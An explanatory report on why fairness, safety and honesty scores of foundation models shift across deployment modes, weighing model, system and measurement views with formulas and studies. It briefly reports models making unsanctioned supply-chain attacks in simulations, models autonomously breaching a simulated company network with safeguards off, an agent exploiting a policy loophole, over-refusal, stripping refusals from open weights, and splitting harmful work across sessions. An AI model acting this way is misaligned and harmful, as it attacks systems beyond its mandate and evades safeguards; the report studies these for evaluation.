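# Why a model's measured properties change with how it is deployed

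## Four ways of using one model and what is measured in each

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once, on broad data, and that other people then adapt to many jobs. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. Its examples were BERT and GPT-3, which work on text, and CLIP, which matches images with captions. Most of the training is self-supervised, which means the model learns by predicting missing pieces of raw data, such as the next word of a web page, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Training produces a list of numbers called weights (175 billion of them in GPT-3) and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output.

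Developers, customers and regulators test such models for fairness, safety and honesty. The same weights can give quite different results when they are used in another way, with an effect changing in size or direction, yet the results tend to circulate as facts about the model. Looking at what the computer calculates and what the tester records in each use helps explain how this can happen.

A deployment mode is a way of using a model. This report distinguishes four: the frozen feature extractor, the prompted model, the fine-tuned model and the agent. A configuration is one exact setup within a mode, defined by its weights, system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text), tools, surrounding code, sampling settings and safeguards.

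### What the computer calculates in each mode

Inside a neural network every input becomes a vector, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long, before it becomes an answer. A deployer can stop there, take the vector and train a small classifier on it. The big model's weights do not move, which is why engineers call it a frozen feature extractor, and the small classifier is the head. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, did this with hospital records. They turned 13,645 admissions into text, ran each one through a frozen medical language model and averaged the internal vectors over the whole text to get one vector h per admission. Then they trained the head

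z = Wh + b

where z holds seven scores, one per diagnosis category, and the highest score wins. W and b were the only numbers that training changed. The head picked the right category for 88.86% of the test admissions. The language model itself wrote nothing, so a refusal rate, for one, would have no meaning in this setup. The method also has a ceiling, which *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, points out: a linear head can reweigh what the vectors already hold, but it cannot rearrange them for an unfamiliar domain.

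In prompted mode the deployer trains nothing at all. The model receives a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A tester can let the model write, token after token, and read the result. Or the tester can supply the candidate answers and check which of them the model makes most probable. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. For a prompt x and a candidate answer y with tokens y₁ to yₘ,

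log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

and the candidate with the largest sum counts as the model's answer. Each further token can only lower the sum, so long answers tend to lose for no good reason, and testers often divide by length to correct for it. When the candidates are just the letters A to D, a single token settles the matter.

A model's written answer can differ from the answer found by comparing probabilities. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". A user reads C, while a tester who looks only at the first token takes the word "A" as the answer. Testers choose between the methods partly by convention. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025),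 comparing probabilities is more common for models that have only been pre-trained, and matching the written answer is standard for models trained for conversation. The choice also depends on access. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces hide the probabilities, so outside testers have only the text. Some bias studies use both methods. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) repeated its test of the model Llama 3.1 8B by putting each answer letter after the prompt in turn and keeping the most probable version.

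Fine-tuning reopens the weights. The deployer goes on training with examples of the new task, and this changes some or all of the numbers that the developer shipped. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, which for GPT-3 meant storing another 350 GB for every task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed something much cheaper, low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

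(W₀ + BA)x

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is tiny. For a matrix 12,288 numbers on a side and r = 4, training adjusts about 98,000 numbers where full fine-tuning would adjust 151 million. B starts at zero, so training sets out from exactly the original model. With r = 4, and with LoRA applied to only some of GPT-3's matrices, the file for each new task shrank to 35 MB.

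LoRA keeps W₀ fixed, but the layer's output depends on the sum of W₀ and the learned update, so the vectors inside the model change, unlike those in a frozen model. The result of fine-tuning also depends on the method. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different internal structure.

For plain performance the choice between freezing and fine-tuning can be enormous. *Now We Know?* (2026) compared both regimes for models that work on satellite data. One of them, TerraMind, had to map sea ice with a simple linear head on top. It scored 0.092 frozen and 0.627 fine-tuned, on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions where 1 is perfect. Someone who had seen only the frozen result would probably have thrown the model away. (Fine-tuning did not always help. In some settings where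 the model cut its images into coarse patches, it seems to have made the features worse.)

An agent is a model run in a loop by surrounding code, called the scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools. When the model writes a request to use a tool, such as a database query, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. The weights may be the same ones that run a chat assistant. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of messages and tool calls, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Anthropic also states that a test of an agent tests the scaffold and the model together. The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts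 in a row must succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

| Mode | What stays fixed | What the deployer adds | What a tester can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen feature extractor | All pre-trained weights | A head and the data to train it | The head's decisions |
| Prompted model | All weights | Instructions and examples | Text, or probabilities of candidate answers |
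| Fine-tuned model | The architecture; under LoRA also the original matrices, but not their sum with the new ones | Training data, and changed or added weights | Whatever the new task produces |
| Agent | Usually all weights | Scaffold, tools and permissions | Text, tool calls and their effects |

The modes mix in practice. A company may fine-tune a model and then run it as an agent.

### Fairness, safety and honesty as numbers

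Fairness here means group fairness: the tester splits people by an attribute such as sex and compares results. What to compare is a choice. Accuracy parity requires the system to be right equally often in both groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, for instance that the system invite the same share of women and of men to interview. Equalized odds concerns errors. Write Y for the truth (1 for a qualified person, 0 for an unqualified one), Ŷ for the system's decision and G for the group. Equalized odds then requires

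P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Equalized odds requires that qualified people pass at the same rate in every group, and that unqualified people also pass at the same rate in every group. Real systems fall short of this. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) measures by how much, adding the gap between groups in true positive rate (the share of qualified people who pass) to the gap in false positive rate (the share of unqualified people who pass).

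These measures can give different results for the same comparison. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a fairness benchmark for medical imaging, compared head-only training with LoRA and averaged the results over three image collections. AUC measures how reliably a system ranks sick patients above healthy ones (50 is chance, 100 is perfect). It was 0.53 points higher for men under head-only training, but 1.95 points higher for women under LoRA. The benchmark's equalized-odds measure, where higher means fairer, barely changed, from 96.08 to 96.18. Differences this small may well be noise, but a tester who published only one of the two measures would have reported either a reversal or almost no change.

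Safety tests for models that write text mostly measure refusal. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It should be reported separately for harmful and harmless requests, because a model that declines everything would score 100% on the harmful ones. Declining harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen process on a laptop, is called over-refusal. Neither rate is enough for an agent, which can delete files or pass on a password without writing anything objectionable. Testers therefore also count an agent's unsafe actions, using its tool calls and the state of the environment afterwards.

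Even a refusal rate depends on how the tester reads the output. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared answers inferred from first-token probabilities with the text that models then wrote, and the two differed in refusal rates as well as in the options chosen. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also cautions that most safety metrics are proxies. For example, testers measure whether a model can supply information relevant to a biological attack, rather than whether it helps someone carry one out.

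A tester measures accuracy by comparing what a model says with the facts, and honesty by comparing what it says with what it appears to believe. The tester has to infer the belief indirectly, for example by asking the same question several times in neutral wording with nothing at stake. Suppose a shop's assistant, when asked this way, keeps answering that a certain kettle is not dishwasher-safe. The shop then instructs the assistant to promote the kettle, and a customer asks whether it is dishwasher-safe. If the assistant says yes, the answer is dishonest, even if the manufacturer has since changed the design and the kettle now is dishwasher-safe. If the assistant says no after the redesign, the answer is honest but wrong. People can disagree about whether "belief" is the right word for a stable pattern of answers, but the measurement only requires the pattern to be stable.

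### What "the model's score" leaves out

All of these numbers have the same four ingredients. Write a score as

S(w, c, D, r)

where w stands for the weights, c for the rest of the configuration (prompt, head, tools, scaffold, sampling settings, safeguards), D for the test items and r for the scoring rule, which turns each output into a number. For n test items x₁ to xₙ, the usual score is an average:

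S(w, c, D, r) = (1/n) × [r(output on x₁) + … + r(output on xₙ)]

A fairness gap is the difference between two such averages, one for each group. If the system picks its words partly at random, the tester should also average over repeated runs.

The phrase "the model's score" refers only to w, but a change in c, D or r alone can also change the number. *Look at the Text* (2024) shows this for r, the scoring rule. It tested Gemma-7b-Inst on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the model scored 30.2 by first-token probability and 50.8 by the text of its answers. For Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2, the same change of rule made almost no difference (53.2 and 53.6). No fixed correction can therefore convert one kind of score into the other, and the gap between the two models is 23 points under the first rule and about 3 under the second. The wording of the question can matter as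 much, but that is a matter of test design.

Scoring rules can also produce misleading scores. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem in an agent benchmark. This was scored as a failure, although by Anthropic's account the customer would have been better off.

Fine-tuning changes the weights w themselves. If a laboratory tests the weights w₀ and a deployer then trains them into w₀ + Δw, the laboratory's score was measured on different weights from the ones in use. The score may still be a good guide to the new weights, but someone has to show that it is.

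The notation also helps to clarify the distinction evaluators draw between model-level and system-level evaluations. A model-level evaluation tests a model apart from any particular product, usually by direct prompting. A system-level evaluation tests the finished application with its prompts, tools, safeguards and users. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia et al., 2024) likewise puts tools and guardrails outside the model. It gives the example of a self-parking car, whose object-recognition model can perform well without the car being safe, because the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

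Every evaluation has a c, including those called "model-level", because weights produce no output until somebody writes a prompt, trains a head or builds a loop. In a model-level evaluation, the tester picks the c, and customers may never encounter it. Whether the score can still describe the model itself is in dispute.

### A toy case

Suppose a frozen encoder represents each job applicant as two numbers. Qualified members of group A get (2, 1) and qualified members of group B get (2, −1), so only the second number differs between the groups. A head computes a weighted sum of the two numbers and passes applicants who score at least 1.8.

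| Head weights | Score in group A | Score in group B | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | Both groups |
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | Group A only |
| (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 | Group B only |

With the same encoder, the gap in true positive rates is zero for the head (1, 0), 100 points in favour of group A for (1, 0.5), and 100 points in favour of group B for (1, −0.5). A head (1, v) gives group A a score of 2 + v and group B a score of 2 − v, so both groups pass only while v lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Training could easily produce a head outside that range, because it fits the head to past decisions, and if those decisions favoured group A, a positive v reduces the training error.

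The encoder also contributes to the difference between the two scores. That difference is 2v, where v comes from the head and 2 is the distance the encoder puts between the groups' second features. If the encoder had given both groups a second feature of 0, no head could have scored them differently. Shkabrii and colleagues prove a general result with the same structure for linear heads. The distance between the groups' average outputs cannot exceed a product of several factors, chiefly the largest weight in the head and a measure of how strongly the features depend on the group. This upper bound is loose when one of the groups is rare.

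They also ran a real experiment close to the toy case. They froze DINOv2, an image model, and trained a small network and then a linear head on its vectors to predict from photographs of celebrities whether the person is young. Ordinary training produced an equalized-odds gap of 35.3 points between women and men. A training method that steers information about gender away from the head's input reduced the gap to 7.1 points, and the system kept at least 95% of its average precision. Of the original 35.3 points, 7.3 came from true positives and 28 from false positives, meaning that the system labelled people who were not young as young much more often in one sex than in the other.

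*Stranger Things* (2026) found a similar drop for objects rather than people. Image classifiers do worse when an object appears outside its usual surroundings, and with a frozen DINOv3 model the gap between usual and unusual settings was 23.9 points. Training the head on images of objects pasted into other scenes, with no other change, reduced the gap to 6.0 points. The paper tentatively suggests that the remaining gap comes from the frozen vectors, where an object and its usual neighbours may be too entangled for any linear head to separate.

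## Three views of what a score describes

Researchers disagree about what a score published under a model's name describes. Some take the model view, that certain properties belong to the weights and stay with them wherever they are deployed. Others take the system view, that safety and fairness exist only in a deployed system, with its users and safeguards, so a score for the bare model describes something no customer will use. A third group takes the measurement view, which draws on the theory of educational testing. They think a score describes a measuring procedure, and anyone who wants to rely on it in another setting has to estimate how well it applies there. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form.

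### The model view

Behaviour often changes when a tester swaps one model for another and keeps everything else the same. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.) The simulation alone cannot explain a difference between models, so some of the tendency must come from the weights, and every product built on those weights starts out with it. A developer who trains the tendency away removes it from all those products, including ones the developer doesn't know about.

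In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the AI law researcher Cullen O'Keefe defended a modest version of this view. O'Keefe was replying to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in March of that year that safety is, with a few exceptions, not a model property. O'Keefe granted them several important points. The reply's main point is that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules do not help because choosing well takes skill. This is easy to accept, but it is a weaker claim than a published score implies. A developer can have good reason to train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and still not know how often any particular product built on it will refuse them.

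For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the model itself may be the only place to put safeguards. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor and filter what goes in and out, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) points out, but people who download a model can alter it however they like. An essay on biological risks, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, concludes that a safeguard has to be in the weights, because a bad actor can take the weights without the surrounding software.

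Refusal training and data filtering both build safeguards into a model's weights, but refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, anyone with the weights can remove the refusals and get at that knowledge directly. *Deep Ignorance* describes filtering the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Knowledge therefore seems more like a property of the model than refusal does. However, when the AI Security Institute assessed filtering for open-weight protein models in October 2026, it found the method effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

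### The best system anyone could build

Capability scores allow a stronger version of the model view. Let K be the set of all configurations that a test allows. Each configuration c in K, together with the weights w, makes one system. The reported score is then roughly the best score that any of these systems can reach:

reported score of w ≈ max S(w, c, D, r), over all c in K

The test items D and the scoring rule r stay fixed, and the maximum no longer depends on any single c. In practice, developers work towards it by trying out prompts and sampling settings, and sometimes by letting a model attempt a question many times and keeping the best answer. In arithmetic, the same weights will score differently if the model must answer at once, if it may work step by step, and if it may also use a calculator. Only the highest of these scores counts, but the purpose of the test limits K, as when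 a mathematics exam bans the calculator, which most do.

The maximum is most useful for assessing dangerous abilities, because an attacker will also look for the best system. If skilled testers with every tool they can think of cannot get a model to break into a network, a chat product built on the same weights probably cannot do it either. In 2024 the AI Security Institute published a template for such "inability" arguments about cyberattacks.

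The AI Security Institute's tests of December 2026 come close to a search for the maximum. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and let models attack it without human help. Its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that both models succeeded in every completed run, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

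Because safeguards can block an attack but do not make a model a better hacker, the result is an upper estimate of what the public product could do to this network. The institute warns that the result does not reflect performance with safeguards on. The absence of defenders and the setup error also raise the score, though a real company's network may be weaker than Zero Energy. Since 12 out of 12 is the highest possible score, the institute has found the maximum for GPT-6.2 Astra on this test.

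GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. The formula covers every configuration in K, but the testers could try only a few, and the best score among those may be well below the true maximum. In an earlier study, the AI Security Institute ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, through simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the operator. A model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, so the reliability of an upper limit based on failures depends on how thoroughly the testers searched for configurations that succeed.

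Fairness and refusal have no such maximum, or at least none that could tell two models apart. Everyone who searches for a model's best capability score is trying to raise it, but a refusal rate can be pushed in either direction. Anyone can wrap any model in a filter that blocks every message, which gives a refusal rate of 100% on harmful requests, and anyone who can strip out the refusals can push the rate towards zero. These limits are the same for a carefully trained model and a carelessly trained one. A tester could also require the system to answer harmless requests, but this produces a curve of trade-offs between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the deployer chooses the product's position on that curve.

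Fairness has the same problem. A hiring system that rejects every applicant has no gap between groups, whatever model it uses. The toy encoder in the previous section gave a gap of 100 points in favour of either group, depending only on the head. The bound that Shkabrii and colleagues proved for linear heads comes closest to a maximum for unfairness, but a deployer who fine-tunes the encoder must recalculate it. For fairness and refusal, the model view must therefore depend instead on the claim that the typical value carries over from one product to the next.

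### The system view

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), the essay O'Keefe was answering, bases its argument on what information a model receives. Suppose someone asks a model to write an email that warns the recipient of an urgent project deadline and asks them to open an attachment. Many honest people send such emails. If this one is part of a phishing attack, the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. Making the model refuse to write phishing emails would therefore require making it refuse to write any emails.

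Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, such as how to grow cells in a laboratory, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false content did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise accurate news stories for someone who then adds misleading context.

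In all three cases the user breaks none of the model's rules, so the argument differs from the complaint about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but better training cannot give the model the missing information about what the user will do next.

They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to make them without knowing anything about the user. Verbatim copies of copyrighted text are another exception. They originally listed intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person consented. They also limit the essay mainly to misuse, and think the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias. Their disagreement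 with O'Keefe is smaller than the two titles suggest, because both sides accept some safety work on models and differ over how much to expect from it.

The premise about missing context also fits agents somewhat less well than chat. An agent that builds the fake web page, writes the email and sends it has the malicious part in its context, and could in principle refuse. Still, an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a separate session or a different model, so that none of them has the full context.

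Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They would also change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. They argue that people can always misuse a model, so red teams should aim to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as automating a cyberattack from start to finish. The Zero Energy test gave roughly this kind of warning. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. The maximum is therefore useful under the system view too, as information about what defenders will face.

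Another response is to supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that providers verify who their users are and show outputs with both harmless and harmful uses only to verified people. The right answer to a request would then depend on the user's credentials, so a tester would need to know those credentials as well as the model's refusal rate.

More recent guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), turns the system view into instructions for testers. It describes how the same fault can take different forms in different products. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may go on to process the wrong refund. The institute wants evaluators to access the system the way users do, with the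 same tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions. It also wants them to treat certain failures as unacceptable whatever the overall score. Where there is no clear pass mark, it suggests comparing the system with its previous version or with people who do the same job.

The most formal statement of the view comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

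B = f(M, S, C)

where M stands for the weights, S for the scaffolding (in their broad sense: prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools) and C for the context, meaning the users, the task and the human oversight. Their example is two clinical systems on identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies, and it commits to nothing until it has them. No test of the weights alone can tell these two systems apart.

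This proves only that M alone does not determine B. If S and C had little effect in practice, a score for the model would still be a good forecast, so we need evidence of how large their effect is. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders record which features of an interaction 16 well-known benchmarks scored. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by flagging uncertainty or citing sources. Only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works.

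They then ran three models in four scaffolds, from a plain chatbot to a prompt that explicitly asked for help with checking. Coders rated 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for help with checking, without knowing which scaffold each came from. The explicit prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in all four scaffolds. Llama 4 Scout's score varied little and was highest as a plain chatbot.

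Two models that started nearly level ended up 1.67 points apart on a two-point scale. The study is small, with 60 transcripts per model, and the prompt asked for exactly what the coders were rating, so part of the finding is that one model followed an instruction and the other ignored it. Even so, testing the plain chatbot could not have revealed this difference. The result also counts against an extreme system view, because a scaffold that produced the effect by itself would have produced it in GPT-4o too.

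The best practical argument for the model view is that system-level testing makes comparison harder. Laboratories can compare results from a benchmark that runs the same way on every model, but deployed systems all differ and nobody can test every one. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that current practice often puts comparability ahead of validity. They propose running every model in the same few fixed scaffolds. Singapore AISI lists comparing results across deployments among its open problems.

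### The measurement view

Two careful audits of the same model can give different results without either containing a mistake. In *Position*, a paper on fairness evaluation, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They varied the wording, sampling settings, random seed and kind of text across 3,200 combinations, and counted how often stereotype keywords appeared. They suggest that a typical audit would flag a rate above 5%. All four groups exceeded that rate when the model continued a story, but none did when it wrote a personnel memo.

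The reversal is limited to the overall rate of stereotypes, which crossed a threshold for every group. The gaps between groups, averaged over the kinds of text, stayed at six percentage points or less, and the model did not favour one group in stories and another in memos. Still, an auditor who tested only stories would have flagged the model, and one who tested only memos would have cleared it.

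Vladimirova and colleagues therefore propose Fairness Cards, a form on which testers disclose their prompts, their metrics and how they counted refusals. They say the form would be less urgent if large studies showed that fairness conclusions hold steady across prompts and sampling settings, that different scoring methods agree on the ranking, and that refusals do not exclude some groups more than others.

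Generalizability theory can measure how "steady" a score is. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972, and researchers have long used it on examinations. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil's ability, but also on who marked the essay and which question came up. Older test theory combines influences like the marker and the question into a single error term. Generalizability theory estimates each one separately, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. Here, models would take the place of pupils, and configurations would take the place of markers.

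Write the score of model m in configuration c as

X(m, c) = μ + a(m) + b(c) + e(m, c)

Here μ is the overall average, a(m) is the advantage model m keeps across configurations, b(c) is how easy configuration c is for every model, and e(m, c) is the extra gain or loss specific to model m in configuration c. Claude's large gain from the checking scaffold, which GPT-4o did not share, belongs in e. We assume that a, b and e vary independently around zero, and we ignore the noise from repeated runs.

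Now test every model in the same n configurations and take each model's average. When a tester compares two models, μ and all the b terms cancel, because both models faced the same configurations. What remains is the difference in a and the difference in the averages of e. The average of n independent terms has one nth of the variance of a single term, so the model averages differ from one another with variance

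model variance + (model-by-configuration variance) / n

The generalizability coefficient G is the share of this that comes from lasting differences between models:

G = model variance / (model variance + model-by-configuration variance / n)

Suppose the model variance is 16 and the model-by-configuration variance is 36, so the standard deviations are 4 and 6 points. A model that is 4 points better than average overall will score 2 points below average in a configuration that lowers its score by 6. With one configuration, G is 16/(16 + 36), or 0.31, and with nine it is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.80. If the variation follows a normal distribution, G can also be used to calculate the chance that the truly better of two models scores higher.

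| Configurations tested | Model-by-configuration variance left in the average | G | Chance that the better of two models scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 4 | 9 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 9 | 4 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 21 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 90% |

Adding more test questions in a single configuration would not change the first row, because only n divides the 36. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), on benchmarks that use a language model as the judge, also finds a limit to what extra items can achieve. Testers can run the calculation before they spend any money. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, uses a similar formula to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

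G applies only to comparisons between models. A certificate with a pass mark depends on the level of the score, so the b terms no longer cancel. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports the dependability coefficient for this purpose. If configurations in the toy example also differ in overall difficulty with a variance of 64, the coefficient for nine configurations is 16/(16 + (64 + 36)/9), or 0.59, although G is still 0.80. Real values may be far lower. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated G at about 0.25 for a set of safety benchmarks, with a very wide interval.

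All of this assumes that the configurations resemble random draws from one population. For prompts, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that every variant keep the same task, answer format and scoring mode. Averaging within such a design does not remove the effect of changing the scoring method, so testers have to compare designs or report the difference separately. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes a stronger assumption, treating three styles of prompting as a sample from all the strategies in common use. A frozen encoder with a head on top and an agent with access to a company's email are much harder to place in one population. Testers could learn nothing about the agent from a G of 0.95 over a hundred chat prompts. An attacker also does not draw configurations at random, and a model with a good average score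 may still do badly in the configuration the attacker picks.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is over measurable questions, such as whether models keep the same rank order when the configuration changes. The model view requires the order to hold at least roughly, since otherwise a ranking describes only one setup. On the system view, the order should change wherever the setup changes what the model can see or do. On the measurement view, the answer is the size of the model-by-configuration variance, which could well be small for one property and large for another.

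Fine-tuning is a harder test for the model view because it changes the weights. If bias is a property of the pre-trained model, it should remain after a deployer adds a new head or trains the model further, and a more biased model should lead to a more biased product. Safety training should also survive ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning.

A model may decline to explain how to steal a password and yet use one that it finds in a file. People who think of refusal and honesty as dispositions would expect a model's words and actions to differ in this way only rarely. On the system view, conversation and action are different situations, with different information and incentives, so a tester has to examine each. On the measurement view, the question is whether conversation and action belong to the same population. If they do not, adding more chat prompts will not help a tester predict how the model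 acts.

The views also differ on which number to use for a decision. Someone defending a network wants to know the most an attacker can get a model to do, whereas a hospital cares about the one configuration it has bought. A regulator may want a typical value or a worst case, and what it can ask for depends partly on whether the law covers models or systems.

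## Does bias in a pre-trained model survive a new head or fine-tuning?

On the model view, products built on a more biased model should be more biased. Several groups tested this prediction on language models between 2020 and 2022, and much research depended on the answer. About a third of papers on bias in language processing dealt with word embeddings, tables that give every word one fixed vector. Researchers who removed bias from these vectors assumed that the applications built on them would become fairer too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that they knew of no study that had checked this assumption.

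The models in these studies are small and old by today's standards, so the reported numbers may not hold for current systems. The study designs are still useful because the researchers could raise or lower a model's bias, build an application on each version and compare the results.

### Measuring bias before and after

Intrinsic bias is bias in the pre-trained model itself. Downstream bias is a difference between groups in the results of the finished application. The most common intrinsic measure for embeddings was the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017 and modelled on a psychological test of implicit associations. The tester picks two lists of target words, say stereotypically male jobs (T₁) and stereotypically female jobs (T₂), and two lists of attribute words, here male words (A₁) and female words (A₂). The cosine of two vectors is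 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each job word w gets a score

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A₁ − average cosine of w with the words in A₂

and the bias of the embedding is the effect size

(average s over T₁ − average s over T₂) / standard deviation of s over both lists.

Suppose s is 0.10 for "physician", 0.06 for "engineer", −0.08 for "secretary" and −0.12 for "nurse". The two averages are 0.08 and −0.10, and the standard deviation is 0.092, so the effect size is about 1.95, close to the maximum of 2 for lists of equal length. Yet the cosines in this example hardly differ, so a large effect size only means that the two lists barely overlap.

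Downstream measures compare how well an application works for different groups. WinoBias, for example, tests pronoun resolution, which means deciding whom a pronoun refers to. One of its sentences is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and a second version replaces "he" with "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both. Downstream bias is the system's score on the stereotypical versions, such as the one with "he", minus its score on the others. For a hate speech detector, a tester can compare precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are hate speech) or recall (the share of hate speech that the detector flags) between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women.

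Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used two methods to make many versions of an embedding with different amounts of bias. In the first, they deleted up to 5% of the training text, removing stereotypical sentences to lower the bias or sentences that defy the stereotype to raise it. In the second, they trained the embedding normally and then moved the vectors for words such as "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together. They then fed each version, frozen, into a new network, trained the network for its task, and correlated the embedding's WEAT score with the network's bias on that task.

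No trend held across tasks. The closest was a moderate positive correlation for pronoun resolution with word2vec embeddings, but it disappeared with fastText, an embedding algorithm that builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. For recall on English hate speech, editing the finished vectors produced a positive correlation, while deleting training text produced a negative one.

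The choice of embedding did matter. Before any editing, the hate speech detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men when it used fastText, and 4 points lower when it used word2vec. So the model view is right that something in the vectors affects the product, including the direction of the gap, but WEAT could not predict what the effect would be.

### What fine-tuning adds

All of those vectors were frozen. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the weights change too. They used the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the theory that stereotypes a model learns in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on two tasks. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography with the pronouns removed, using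 a collection of over 400,000 biographies. The second was to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where the concern is that a classifier will flag harmless comments because they mention, say, gay people.

For the biographies, intrinsic bias was how much more likely the model was to predict "she" than "he" in sentences like "she is a nurse". Downstream bias was the true positive rate for biographies that had used "she", divided by the rate for those that had used "he". Before fine-tuning RoBERTa, Steed and colleagues added random noise to its word vectors or subtracted an estimated gender direction at various strengths. In the most extreme version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers, which removed the effects of pre-training.

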